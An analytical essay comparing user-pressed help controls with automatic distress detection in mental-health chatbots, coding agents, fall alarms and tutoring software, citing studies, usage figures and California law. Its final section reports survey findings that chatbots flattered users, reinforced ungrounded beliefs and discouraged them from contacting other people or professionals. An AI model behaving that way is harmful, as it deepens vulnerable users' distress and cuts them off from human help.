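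Finding enough cases is hard. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% held within a smaller group, a team would have to examine about 67,000 of its members to find 100 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even with 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Paying members of the group to write test conversations is more practical, though staged messages may differ from real ones.

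The people who label the test conversations can introduce the same error. If they don't know the dialect, they may misread a message just as the detector does, and the detector will then score well for agreeing with them. People who write in that dialect, preferably the users themselves, should therefore help with the labelling.

A poor help control can make this problem worse. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Objective* warns that people who can't use a system may be missing from its data, especially if they also can't report their difficulties, and so "become invisible". If a company trains its detector on the conversations of users who pressed the help button, the training data will leave out people who couldn't use the button.

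A gap is hard to correct even after a team has found it. The system can't apply a lower threshold to one group without knowing who belongs to it. Asking people whether they are autistic or have had a stroke is intrusive, and guessing from their writing is arguably worse. The detector could instead compare each user's messages with their earlier ones, so that short sentences count only if they are unusual for that person. But the company would then have to keep a history of each user's writing, and the method wouldn't work for new users.

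### Menus and free text in a chatbot for teenagers

*Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* (Charles, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how people cope with fixed choices and with free text. In the study, 224 Australian school students (mean age 16.8) tried two versions of a prototype that directed people to support for problems such as cyberbullying. They chose from menus in one version and typed freely in the other. Each student used both versions, in random order, while playing characters from short written scenarios.

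Overall, 141 students said their character had clicked a link to a support service with the free-text version and 142 said so with the menus, or 63% in each case. Students reported similar trust in both versions but rated the menus slightly easier to use, at 3.62 out of 5 against 3.45. When asked which they would use to find support, 41% of students chose free text, 33% the menus and 26% neither.

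Users' comments suggest that the two versions suited different people. In fourteen comments, users valued describing the problem in their own words, while in six they said the menu prompts helped to frame it and in five they liked not having to type. Even if a product's average results are the same with both methods, removing one could still shut some users out.

Some students found that the free-text version didn't understand them. One complained that "it just kept saying 'please re-phrase that'", and another comment linked the bot's misunderstanding to greater distress. Charles and colleagues had trained the software mainly on adults' language, with input from only a handful of younger people, and they recommend collecting far more from adolescents. Detectors face a similar problem because they also have to classify what people mean. But the study didn't compare adults with adolescents,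 so it can't show how much the training data mattered.

The prototype matched messages to prewritten answers, and a current language model would probably handle teenagers' phrasing much better. The students were also acting out somebody else's problem in a classroom, with a staff member present. A frightened teenager alone with a phone might find it harder to type an explanation, or might not recognise their situation in any of the menu options.

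### Whom each method leaves out

A visible control helps people who can't easily phrase a request, such as someone with aphasia or a customer working in a second language. They can point to what they want, provided they understand the label. A model that detects when users need help can also assist those who can't find or operate the control, such as a blind user whose screen reader announces only "button" or a caller who has forgotten the spoken command.

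A stroke can leave a person with aphasia and a weak hand, so they may both miss the help button and write messages that the detector misreads. Adding an untested detector to a badly built button would do little for them. They need a large button with a clear symbol, or a detector tested on people who write as they do.

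## How often people ask and how often the system acts first

Wysa's app has both a help button and a detector, and the company has published how often each one starts an intervention. *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises* (2024) covers 19,950 users and about 53,000 conversations across 99 countries. Over one year, the app recorded a crisis for 1,038 of those users, or 5.2%. In 82% of the crisis instances, the AI flagged the risk and the user then confirmed having thoughts of self-harm or suicide. In the other 18%, users started the intervention themselves.

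The 82% therefore depended on the user as well as the software. The ISRCTN clinical trial registry describes this process in a trial of Wysa. When the app detects language that suggests a risk of harm, it asks the user whether it has understood correctly. If the user confirms, the app opens the SOS pathway, which links to local helplines and reminds the user that a chatbot can't help in an emergency. Users can also open the pathway themselves with the SOS button.

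Wysa did this study of its own app, which it markets to employers, and released the figures alongside the news that 400 users had credited the app with saving their lives. The system studied is also older, and a current language model would probably recognise more indirect expressions of distress. The 5.2% is a poor guide to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because many people open Wysa when they already feel bad.

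### What Wysa's users did next

After users confirmed they were in crisis, the app repeatedly encouraged them to call a helpline. Only 2.4% did, according to Wysa's press release. That is about 25 people if the percentage refers to the 1,038 users. Another 49.2% used their safety plan, a list of warning signs, calming activities, contacts and reasons to live that they had drawn up with the app. The release also says 46.6% used a grounding exercise, such as controlled breathing.

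Wysa concludes that few people feel ready to seek professional help even in a crisis. This fits the reluctance about immediate handoffs in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, but there are other possible explanations. Some users may already have had a therapist or found that the exercise was enough. Someone who dialled the number on another phone might not appear in the app's data. The press release also doesn't separate users who pressed the button from those the AI flagged, so it can't show whether people who ask for help are readier to call.

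About 31% of the crises occurred between 6 pm and midnight and another 28% after midnight, so a button that connected people to a counsellor only during office hours would have failed in most of them.

### Why the AI may not have found 82% of users in crisis

The 82% in the press release's headline, "AI Detects 82% of Mental Health App Users in Crisis", is a share of the crises that the app recorded. The app recorded a crisis only if the AI or the user had started the SOS pathway, so the figure is not the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of all people in crisis whom it flags.

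Suppose the app recorded 100 crises, 82 of them flagged by the AI, and missed another 100 because the AI didn't flag them and the user didn't press the button. The AI would have found 82 of 200 crises, or 41%. Wysa's figures are consistent with that rate, but also with much higher or lower ones.

The 82% also excludes people who answered "no" to the AI's question. Some were presumably fine, and the AI had misread them. Others may have been in trouble and unwilling to say so. If so, the detector was right about them, but its question didn't get them to the SOS pathway.

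The split also doesn't show how many people would have asked for help unprompted. Once the AI has opened the SOS pathway, the user has no reason to press the button that opens it. The detector's share therefore includes some people who were about to press the button. If Wysa had made its detector slower, the button's share would probably have been higher, even if people were no more willing to ask for help.

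The headline also presents a share of instances as a share of users. If five users each triggered the detector nine times in a year and ten others each pressed the button once, the AI would have detected 45 of 55 instances, or 82%, but only five of the 15 users. Wysa's summary doesn't include the number of instances per user.

Even the division into two groups is unclear. Wysa's *Employee Mental Health Risk Mitigation Explainer* (2023) lists four triggers for the SOS pathway: detection in conversation, clinical screenings, daily mood scores and the button. If the study counted screenings as AI detection, some of the 82% came from people who had reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, which is closer to asking for help than to being detected.

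The figures support keeping the button. Each of the 1,038 users had at least one recorded instance, and users started the pathway themselves in 18% of instances, which is at least 187 times. The AI might have flagged some of these people later, but a company that removed the button would be relying on it to do so.

### Estimating the crises that nobody recorded

A company could estimate how many users in crisis it has missed by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The company would treat users flagged by its detector as one catch and users who pressed the help button as the other.

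Suppose that in one month the detector correctly flags 200 people in crisis, 60 people in crisis press the button, and 30 people appear in both groups. The detector has found 30 of the 60 people who pressed, or half. If it also finds half of everyone else in crisis, its 200 flags imply a total of 400. The general formula is:

total ≈ (people flagged × people who pressed) ÷ people in both groups

Together, the detector and the button found 230 different people (200 + 60 − 30), so the estimate implies that 170 got no help from either. But the formula works only if pressing the button doesn't change someone's chance of being flagged, and there are two reasons to doubt this.

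Some people, such as those ashamed of their state, are hard to reach by either route. Suppose 500 people are in crisis and half of them speak openly. Of the open half, the detector flags 70% and 20% press the button. Of the guarded half, it flags 10% and 4% press the button. The totals are still 200 flags and 60 presses, but if flags and presses are unrelated within each half, 36 people appear in both groups. The formula then gives 333 people, 167 too few.

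When the detector acts before people press, it causes the opposite error. In the first example, 20 of the 30 people in both groups might no longer press because the detector has already opened the help page. The company would then count 200 flags, 40 presses and an overlap of 10, and the estimate would double from 400 to 800. Because the two errors can offset each other, a plausible total isn't evidence that the method has worked.

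Even this rough estimate isn't possible from Wysa's published figures. The 82% and 18% add up to 100%, so each instance is counted in only one group, and the overlap is unknown. The company would need to report how many users the system flagged, how many pressed for help, and how many were in both groups, with the times of the flags and presses to show which came first.

### Checking one detector against another

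A company can run a second detector over stored conversations to look for missed cases without delaying help. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. Ash has two safeguards. The chat model is meant to respond to signs of risk itself, and a separate classifier also checks for them.

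The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model flagged 800 of them for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's classifier had flagged 456 of these when they took place. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80.

If all 456 of the classifier's flags were correct, it found 456 of 536 real cases, or 85%. The clinicians didn't review those flags, so the true share may be lower. In 77 of the 80 conversations the classifier missed, the chat model gave crisis resources on its own.

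The three remaining cases show how much the number of misses depends on what qualifies as help. In one, the chat model got the user to commit to contacting another person but didn't give a hotline number. In another, it talked someone out of self-harm without mentioning any resources, and the user later left grateful feedback. Stamatis and colleagues counted both as failures, which is strict but makes the result easier to compare with other products.

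To check for people in trouble whom the judge had missed, clinicians also read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing the judge's ratings. They found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, and the chat model had given crisis resources in all six. From this, the researchers calculate that Ash probably fails to offer resources to someone at risk in no more than 0.5% of all conversations. This is limited reassurance, because only about 1% of the conversations involved such a risk. With just six cases, the chat model's true success rate at offering resources to people at risk could be as low as 54%.

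The audit also can't find distress that doesn't appear in the text. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours, in which red meant being about to self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't trigger. A clinician who saw only the later conversation would probably have missed the danger too. Because the audit compares detectors with each other, it doesn't show how many of these users would have pressed a help button.

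### When a coding agent stops and when its user stops it

Coding agents provide much larger counts of both kinds of intervention. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic measured how often users interrupted the agent and how often the agent stopped to ask them something. It counted interruptions per turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

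People who had used Claude Code for around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude act without step-by-step approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would require more interruptions.

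Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as tasks got harder, but their rate rose more slowly. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so more questions don't necessarily mean better judgement.

The table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop. Claude sorted the reasons in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

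| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other data about a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
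| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The two kinds of stop mostly dealt with different problems. Claude tended to stop when it knew it needed something from the user, such as a decision or a password. Users often interrupted because Claude was missing something and had carried on anyway. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, so a team that removed the stop button because Claude asks so many questions would lose the main protection against such mistakes.

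People don't always press the stop button because something has gone wrong. At least 14% of interruptions came from people who had what they needed or wanted to do the next part themselves. The reasons customer service callers ask for a human are probably just as mixed, since some prefer talking to a person. The study also can't show how often Claude went wrong and nobody stopped it, so neither the 5% nor the 9% measures how well users catch mistakes.

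### What carries over to people in distress

The rates from Claude Code don't carry over to the late-night chat. When the coding agent is in difficulty, the user is alert, often has tests to check the result against, and loses little by interrupting. In the late-night chat, the user is the one in difficulty, and exhaustion or shame may affect the judgement they need to press the button. Claude Code asks when it is unsure how to do its own work, while a distress detector has to infer the user's state of mind from what they write.

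The effect of experience may carry over, though. If people use a control more once they know the product, someone in their first crisis is at a disadvantage, because they have probably never pressed the help button. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people who seemed new to the kind of task abandoned troubled sessions 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The study rated skill at the task, not familiarity with the product, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, a chatbot could let users open the help page while they are well, so that it is familiar later.

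Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many people approve them without reading. A chatbot that often asks "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?" after innocent remarks could likewise teach its users to tap "No" without reading. In an app like Wysa, where the user has to confirm the risk the AI detects, someone who tapped "No" out of habit would be missed even after a correct detection.

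### What California will make operators count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that operate companion chatbots in the state to report annually to its Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. They must report how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the preceding calendar year, starting with 2026, and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports on its website.

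The law defines a companion chatbot broadly, as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. An industry coalition led by TechNet complained that an earlier version of this definition covered general-purpose models. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, so the reports won't show how often customers ask for a human.

The figure the law requires mainly covers help that the system starts. The law requires a notification when a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". Someone who presses a permanent help button without writing anything may not have triggered a notification, and the law doesn't require a separate count of presses. It also doesn't require figures for how many people saw the notifications, how many followed them up or how many users the product has.

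Without those figures, companies will be difficult to compare. Suppose someone writes about suicide throughout a five-hour conversation. A chatbot that waits two hours before repeating its banner, as Claude does, would show it three times, while one that shows it after every such message might do so 40 times. The second chatbot's company would report about 13 times as many notifications for the same person. A rise from one year to the next could mean more distress, more users or a lower detection threshold.

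The July 2025 version of the bill would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025). Independent auditors would have checked compliance. TechNet's coalition argued that reports and audits would be expensive for general-purpose models without making users much safer. A count of detections would at least have shown how many led to a referral.

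Two amending laws in September 2026 kept the reporting duty. One of them, SB 1119, may produce better evidence about help controls. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features, first by 1 January 2028 and then every two years. Such a test could show, for example, that half of the children never notice the help button, which a count of notifications could not show. But the law only requires operators to document their design decisions, not to publish the test results. Audits of the child-safety measures will come later, and the public will see only a high-level summary of them.

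### The counts that companies already hold

Companies need some of the missing figures to run their products. Wysa's app has to register when a user answers "no" to its question so that it doesn't open the SOS pathway. Wysa could therefore count these answers, but its summary and press release don't report them, the number of instances per user, or any overlap between flags and presses.

Other companies could also count such events. Anthropic's software has to track when Claude's banner last appeared to keep it from reappearing for two hours, so the company could count how often users see it. OpenAI's staff review flagged conversations before ChatGPT alerts a trusted contact, so OpenAI could report how many alerts they approve and how many they reject. The share approved would be a rough positive predictive value for the detector, as judged by the reviewers. Google could count how many people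 open a crisis line from Gemini's interface and how many dismiss it.

In customer service, Zendesk doesn't charge for AI conversations that a human finishes, so its billing system has to identify them. A count of those conversations would miss customers who asked for a person but hung up before one answered. To include them, a company would have to log every request for a person.

For a product with both a button and a detector, one of the most useful figures would be the share of people who pressed the button before the detector flagged them. A company could calculate it from the times of flags and presses, without publishing any conversations. A high share would mean the button was reaching many people whom the detector missed or flagged late. A low share would be harder to interpret, because few people would have a reason to press the button if the detector were fast.

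## When people cannot ask or do not think they need help

A company's logs can show who pressed a help button, but not why other people didn't. Fleming and Brayne studied people aged over 90 and collected explanations from those concerned. In 141 falls, someone with a call alarm was alone and couldn't get up. The person didn't use the alarm in 113 of these falls, and in 37 of those 113 they were on the floor for more than an hour. Of the 28 falls in which the person did use the alarm, one or perhaps two left them on the floor that long.

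The comments from participants and carers illustrate five different reasons for not asking, and each has a counterpart among chatbot users.

| Reason | In the falls study | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing that something is wrong | A confused woman on the floor thought she had already set off her alarm | A user in a manic episode feels better than ever |
| Being unable to act | A pendant lay on the bedside table, out of reach, all night | A user in a panic can't work through a menu |
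| Not wanting help | "It makes me annoyed if I have to have help" | A user is ashamed of needing anyone |
| Fearing the consequences | A woman left her alarm alone "for fear of being taken into hospital" | A user expects a visit from the police |
| Thinking the help is for someone else | "I don't have to wear it yet" | A user thinks crisis lines are for people in a worse state |

The comments don't show how common each reason was, and one person may have several. Designers still need to separate them, because a bigger button and a better detector each help with only some of them.

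### People who don't know that anything is wrong

Someone in a manic episode may have more energy and confidence than they have had in years. Someone with psychosis experiences a delusion as fact, so if they are frightened, they fear their neighbours, for example, rather than their own state of mind. A person with dementia may forget what has gone wrong before they can tell anyone.

Even a large help button does little for these users, because they have to notice the trouble first. The person who fears the neighbours might press "Talk to a person", but only to report the neighbours. That could still lead to help if the staff member who answers recognises the problem.

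A detector can also misjudge these users. Someone who wants help at four in the morning with a third business plan that week may be manic or may just be starting a business. The messages are probably cheerful and fluent, so a detector built to find suicidal language would not flag them. Recognising a delusion may require facts from outside the chat, since a user who reports being followed by a former partner may be right.

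A clinician often recognises mania from how much a patient has changed, but software may have no earlier behaviour to compare with. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a similar gap in suicide prevention, where past self-harm and suicide attempts are the most reliable signs of future risk but most AI systems have no access to this history.

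Asking users to confirm the problem, as Wysa's app does, doesn't work for people who believe they are well, because they will answer "no".

### People who know but can't act

Two participants in the falls study knew they needed help and wanted it, but had trouble calling for it. One, a care home resident, took over an hour to crawl round her bed to the call bell. The other tried his pendant, but it didn't work because of a power cut the day before.

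A chatbot user may be too drunk, panicked or badly hurt to work the interface. A login, a menu of reasons or a short form may be easy for them when they are sober and calm but impossible in that state. Like a person with a tremor, they need one large button that connects them to help at once.

A detector can work without the user pressing anything, but only while the user keeps writing. Someone who has lost consciousness sends no messages, and the company can't tell that silence from the silence of someone who has gone to bed. The software could check in after a silence, but nearly all silences in a chat are harmless, and an unconscious person can't answer. Even while the user is still writing, a drunk person's misspelled messages may look much like those of someone with dyslexia or someone typing on a bus.

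### People who don't want help

Research suggests that people may not ask for help even when they feel very bad. Those with more severe suicidal thoughts tend to be less willing to seek help, a finding known as help negation. *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation* (Wilson and Deane, 2010) reports that, among 302 Australian university students, those with stronger suicidal thoughts were less inclined to turn to friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to turn to no one. The pattern appeared even when the thoughts were below the level that clinicians would normally treat.

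*Cognitive, affective and social processes involved in help-negation after critical suicidal thoughts* (2013) reports that researchers had already done more than 20 studies of help negation. They still can't fully explain it. Hopelessness, stigma, bad experiences of help and worries about confidentiality account for only part of it, according to *Social Comparison of Mental Health, Deliberate Self-injury and Help-Negation* (Turner, Miller and Deane, 2023). Among the 183 students in that study, those who had injured themselves in more ways were less likely to say they would see a professional about suicidal thoughts, even after the researchers adjusted for distress. The researchers tentatively suggest that some people use self-injury to cope and so see less need for outside help.

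Shame is probably another reason people do not ask for help. *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief* reviews ten quantitative studies of stigma and help-seeking. Six found mainly that stigma discouraged people from seeking help, while two found that it encouraged them. In interviews, people said that shame, embarrassment and fear of others' reactions had kept them silent. *Internalized Stigma and Help-Seeking Across Problems and Targets* found that people who had absorbed more of this stigma were less willing to seek help for suicidal thinking from family, friends or professionals. For ordinary emotional problems, stigma lowered their willingness to approach family and friends but not professionals.

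Help negation isn't universal, though. *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults* reviewed 13 studies of what affects help-seeking and found that people with current or past suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts tended to seek more help. Age may partly explain the difference, but only five of those studies focused on middle-aged or older people. Another reason may be that the student studies asked people what they intended to do, while the review included studies of what people had done. A team therefore can't assume that severe distress will either stop users from pressing a help button or lead them to press it.

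A detector can reach someone who will write about their distress to a chatbot but won't ask a person for help. Ajmani and colleagues regard turning to a chatbot in a crisis as a form of help-seeking, which suggests that this group could be large. The detector fails when users hide their distress from the chatbot too, and even a correct flag achieves little if the user refuses whatever the product offers.

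### Why people in distress turn to AI instead of a person

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan and colleagues studied this group using 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities. Software picked out 2,008 posts that seemed to mention both AI use and severe distress, and the researchers drew themes from a close reading of 230 posts.

They then turned the themes into a survey of 202 US adults. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recent mental health concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, self-injury, emergency care or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in that year. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The table gives their reasons for turning to AI rather than a person. Participants could choose more than one.

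| Reason for turning to AI | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Expecting judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Having nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Being unable to afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Being unable to get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Thinking the concern wasn't serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
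| Fearing what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

These are reasons for choosing a chatbot rather than for ignoring a help button, but several would also apply to a button that leads to a person. More participants worried about being a burden than had nobody to talk to, so some apparently kept quiet to protect people they trusted. A label that makes clear a counsellor is on duty to help might ease that worry, but a team would have to test it.

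Participants also ranked six possible AI responses to a user who says they are having suicidal thoughts. Three kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a handoff to a person. The researchers calculated a score for each participant by subtracting their average rank for the resource-or-handoff responses from their average rank for the others. Scores can range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means the participant favoured resources or a handoff.

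The average was +1.30 among participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with them, and +0.07 among participants with two or more markers of risk. The people at highest risk were therefore, on average, almost indifferent between the two kinds of response and not opposed to resources or a handoff. Opinion was sharply divided on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% of all participants ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

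These are stated preferences about a hypothetical case, and people may choose differently in a real crisis. Everyone in the sample had already chosen AI for support, so people who would go straight to a human are probably under-represented. Still, if the pattern holds, a detector that always triggers an immediate handoff will do so most often for the people least enthusiastic about it.

### People who fear what help will set off

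One participant in the same survey cares for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could look after him if the participant went into hospital. This obstacle is practical rather than a matter of shame, so a kinder message wouldn't remove it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because a call could end in an involuntary stay on a psychiatric ward. They add that an emergency visit can be dangerous for people from minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence.

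A help button fails these users if they don't know what will happen when they press it. The product can show them beforehand whether anyone might send the police and who will see the conversation. Some users will still decide against pressing it if they learn that a counsellor may call emergency services, but their choice will be informed.

Detection can make matters worse for this group. Once users know that some disclosures lead to a staff review or a message to a relative, those who most fear that result have a reason to say less. The detector then has less evidence, and the users lose a place where they felt able to talk. How often this happens is hard to measure, because people who successfully hide their distress leave no sign of it.

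Other people doubt that they would get good help. Mohn, Haga and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts*, surveyed 3,251 adults in Norway, of whom 167, or 5.1%, said they would seek neither help nor information if they had suicidal thoughts. The strongest predictor was low confidence in getting good professional care. This group's confidence averaged 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for everyone else. They also found it harder to talk to friends or family and were more likely to say they would hide depression. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, and people who avoid help may well avoid surveys about it, so the true share could be higher.

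Neither a help button nor a detector can make up for a poor support service. But if the service is better than people expect, the product can show them concrete evidence, such as the current waiting time.

### People who think the help is for someone else

More than a quarter of the participants in the AI survey had judged their concern not serious enough for professional help. Such judgements are also common outside chatbot use. *An exploration of suicidal ideation and attempts, and care use* reports that in Belgium, half of the people with suicidal thoughts who used no health care for their mental health saw no need for it. The paper suggests that some may lack insight into their own condition, while others may be coping well enough. *Care pathways for people with major depressive disorder* cites World Health Organization surveys in 21 countries in which only 57% of people with major depression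 thought they needed treatment.

Someone in this position knows that they are unhappy but doesn't think it is serious. Turner and colleagues describe a theory in which people divide distress into "normal" and "real", and keep widening "normal" to avoid admitting that their own distress is real. Comparing themselves with others helps them do this, because their misery seems unremarkable if everyone they know is exhausted and miserable.

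The evidence conflicts on whether a product could help users by telling them that they are worse off than most people. Earlier studies found that people who thought they were doing better than others sought less help. But in Turner and colleagues' study, students who rated their mental health as worse than other people's were less inclined to seek professional help for suicidal thoughts. A message that convinces someone they are in serious trouble might therefore make them less willing to seek help.

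*Mental health treatment use and perceived treatment need among suicide planners* (Choi, DiNitto and Marti, 2015) used US survey data from 2008 to 2012 and found that more than 30% of people who had planned or attempted suicide received no treatment before or afterwards.

A label such as "SOS" puts off users who do not think they need help. A detector looks more promising because it lets the product raise the subject without waiting for them to decide that they qualify. But people who play down their distress to themselves are likely to do the same in writing, so their messages may look only mildly worrying. *AI Chatbots* (2026), from the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans, cites research in which chatbots responded better at the low and high ends of suicide risk than in the middle. Many of these users' conversations probably fall in the middle.

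### Students who leave the hint button alone

Tutoring software can check a student's work, so it allows a clearer test of whether people ask for help when they need it. Researchers call the failure to do so help avoidance. *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* (2021) reports that students using one logic tutor in autumn 2017 requested a median of zero hints per problem, though some of them presumably didn't need any.

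In *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues (2020) tried to measure students' need for help. They cite Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger's 2000 finding that some students avoid help even when they need it. Their study used Deep Thought, a program in which university students construct logical proofs. It has a "Get Suggestion" button below the workspace and can also show unrequested hints.

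The researchers used earlier students' work to classify each step of a proof by how long it took and how efficiently it led towards a solution. They treated one quick but inefficient step as a reasonable guess, but two in a row as a sign that the student was lost and needed help. They then trained a model to predict, before each step, whether the student was about to need help.

In a controlled study, one group received a hint whenever the model predicted a need, while the other had only the help button. The first group did better on the final test, writing shorter proofs in less time. They also avoided help less during training, but this is weaker evidence than the test result because the researchers measured it with the same classification they had used to build the hint system.

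Unrequested hints don't suit everyone. An earlier study by the same group found that such hints improved test results for students who started with little knowledge. Among well-prepared students, those who used more of these hints tended to do slightly worse, though this could have been chance. *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* cites one study in which students learned more reliably from hints they had asked for. Some students also game such software to get hints that will finish the problem for them.

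Another study cited there found that students made better decisions about help for a whole problem than for a single step. Someone in a long, worsening conversation may have similar trouble deciding at any one message whether to get help, since each message seems only slightly darker than the last.

The experiment shows that people can benefit from help they could have requested with a button but didn't. It provides much less evidence about whether software can recognise distress. Deep Thought had years of earlier proofs to compare with and a fixed goal for every problem, whereas a chatbot has no model solution for how someone's evening should go.

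### What automatic fall detection adds

Fleming and Brayne suggested that automatic fall detectors could particularly help people with severe cognitive impairment. Such a detector can raise the alarm even if the person doesn't notice the problem, can't reach a button or is too proud to ask for help, but only if they are wearing it. A detector inside the pendant would not have protected the participant who hung it on the back of a chair.

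A fall detector also has to work in people's homes. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, trained one on data from 16 students aged 23 to 33, who fell onto an air mattress with a smartwatch on one wrist and a phone on the opposite hip. In offline tests, it scored 88% on a measure that combines the share of falls detected with the share of alarms that were correct, but it produced many false alarms in people's homes. After the researchers retrained it with feedback from ten participants, the score rose to 92% and false alarms dropped considerably.

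Soft falls, which are common among older people, remain a weakness of existing systems. Yasmin and colleagues also cite a count of at least 57 projects on wearable fall detectors for older adults, only 7.1% of which reported real-world testing.

A fall detector can score well on accuracy and still raise too many false alarms for people to live with. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, which used real falls, a specificity of 95.5% meant more than five false alarms an hour because the device checks for falls so often. The most promising method detected over 80% of falls but raised a false alarm every two hours. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a system that did better, with a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 98% and 0.65 false alarms a day, but the test data contained only 270 seconds of falls.

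The same arithmetic applies to a chat detector that judges every message. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 60 messages has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster within conversations, which would lower that figure, but it would still be much higher than 1%.

Buttons can also cause many false alarms. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* reports that 216 users of a Czech alarm service set off 4,409 alarms, of which 4,109 were button presses and 300 were suspected falls reported by the device. Staff classified 2,438 of the alarms as accidental. Even if all 300 fall alerts were accidental, more than half of the button presses were too. An on-screen button is probably harder to press by mistake than one that people carry all day. These counts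 don't include anyone who fell without setting off an alarm, and the split between button and detector in Wysa's app has the same kind of gap.

### Distress that doesn't show in the text

A fall detector measures a physical event, but a detector in a chatbot usually has only what the user writes. Ajmani and colleagues note that people may express distress indirectly or through metaphor, or hide it because of stigma, and Samaritans warns that chatbots may not recognise concealed suicidal thoughts. Even a better classifier won't catch distress that leaves no trace in the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the same problem among clinicians, who judge some people to be at low risk shortly before those people act on thoughts they never expressed.

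Gradual decline leaves a trace, but a detector can miss it, much as it can miss a soft fall. A team that trains its detector on dramatic examples may get good test results and still miss less obvious ones. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* points out that many chatbot evaluations look at a single message and reply, so they can miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

The software could compare the end of a conversation with the beginning. But risk can also decrease during a single conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz note. Software that counts every dark message from the past three hours may flag someone who has since calmed down, while software that checks only the last few messages may miss that someone has been getting worse.

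Samaritans also warns that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which OpenAI has acknowledged. Someone whose distress worsens over several hours is therefore likely to reach their lowest point when the chatbot is least reliable.

### When the chat model is part of the problem

Suppose a user comes to believe that a stranger is sending them messages through song lyrics, and the chatbot spends the evening helping to decode them. By midnight, the conversation contains dozens of replies that treat the messages as real. The chat model bases each new reply on the whole conversation, which makes another such reply more likely. If the same model also has to detect when a user needs help, it must recognise a delusion that its own replies have supported for hours.

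In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 73.8% of participants had encountered sycophancy, or excessive agreement, in a chatbot. 54.0% reported at least one of three more harmful behaviours: reinforcing an ungrounded belief, normalising something harmful, or discouraging the user from talking to other people or professionals. At least one of these three behaviours was reported by 44.1% of participants without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% of those with them, and 90.5% of the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year.

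These figures come from participants' own recollections and count the three behaviours together, so they don't show how often a chatbot reinforced a delusion. Nor do they show whether the chatbots made people worse or whether people who were already unwell had different conversations. How often someone used AI made no clear difference. Only 3.0% of participants said their conversations were often or very often harmful or destabilising, while 74.8% said they were often helpful. A company that relied on user ratings could easily overlook the problem.

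One advantage of a separate classifier is that it didn't write the earlier replies. In research cited in the same paper, language models did worse than clinicians at responding safely to delusions, but sometimes did better than trained clinicians at judging how others responded to suicidal thoughts. The tasks differ, so this is only indirect evidence that a model judges a conversation better when it isn't taking part in it.

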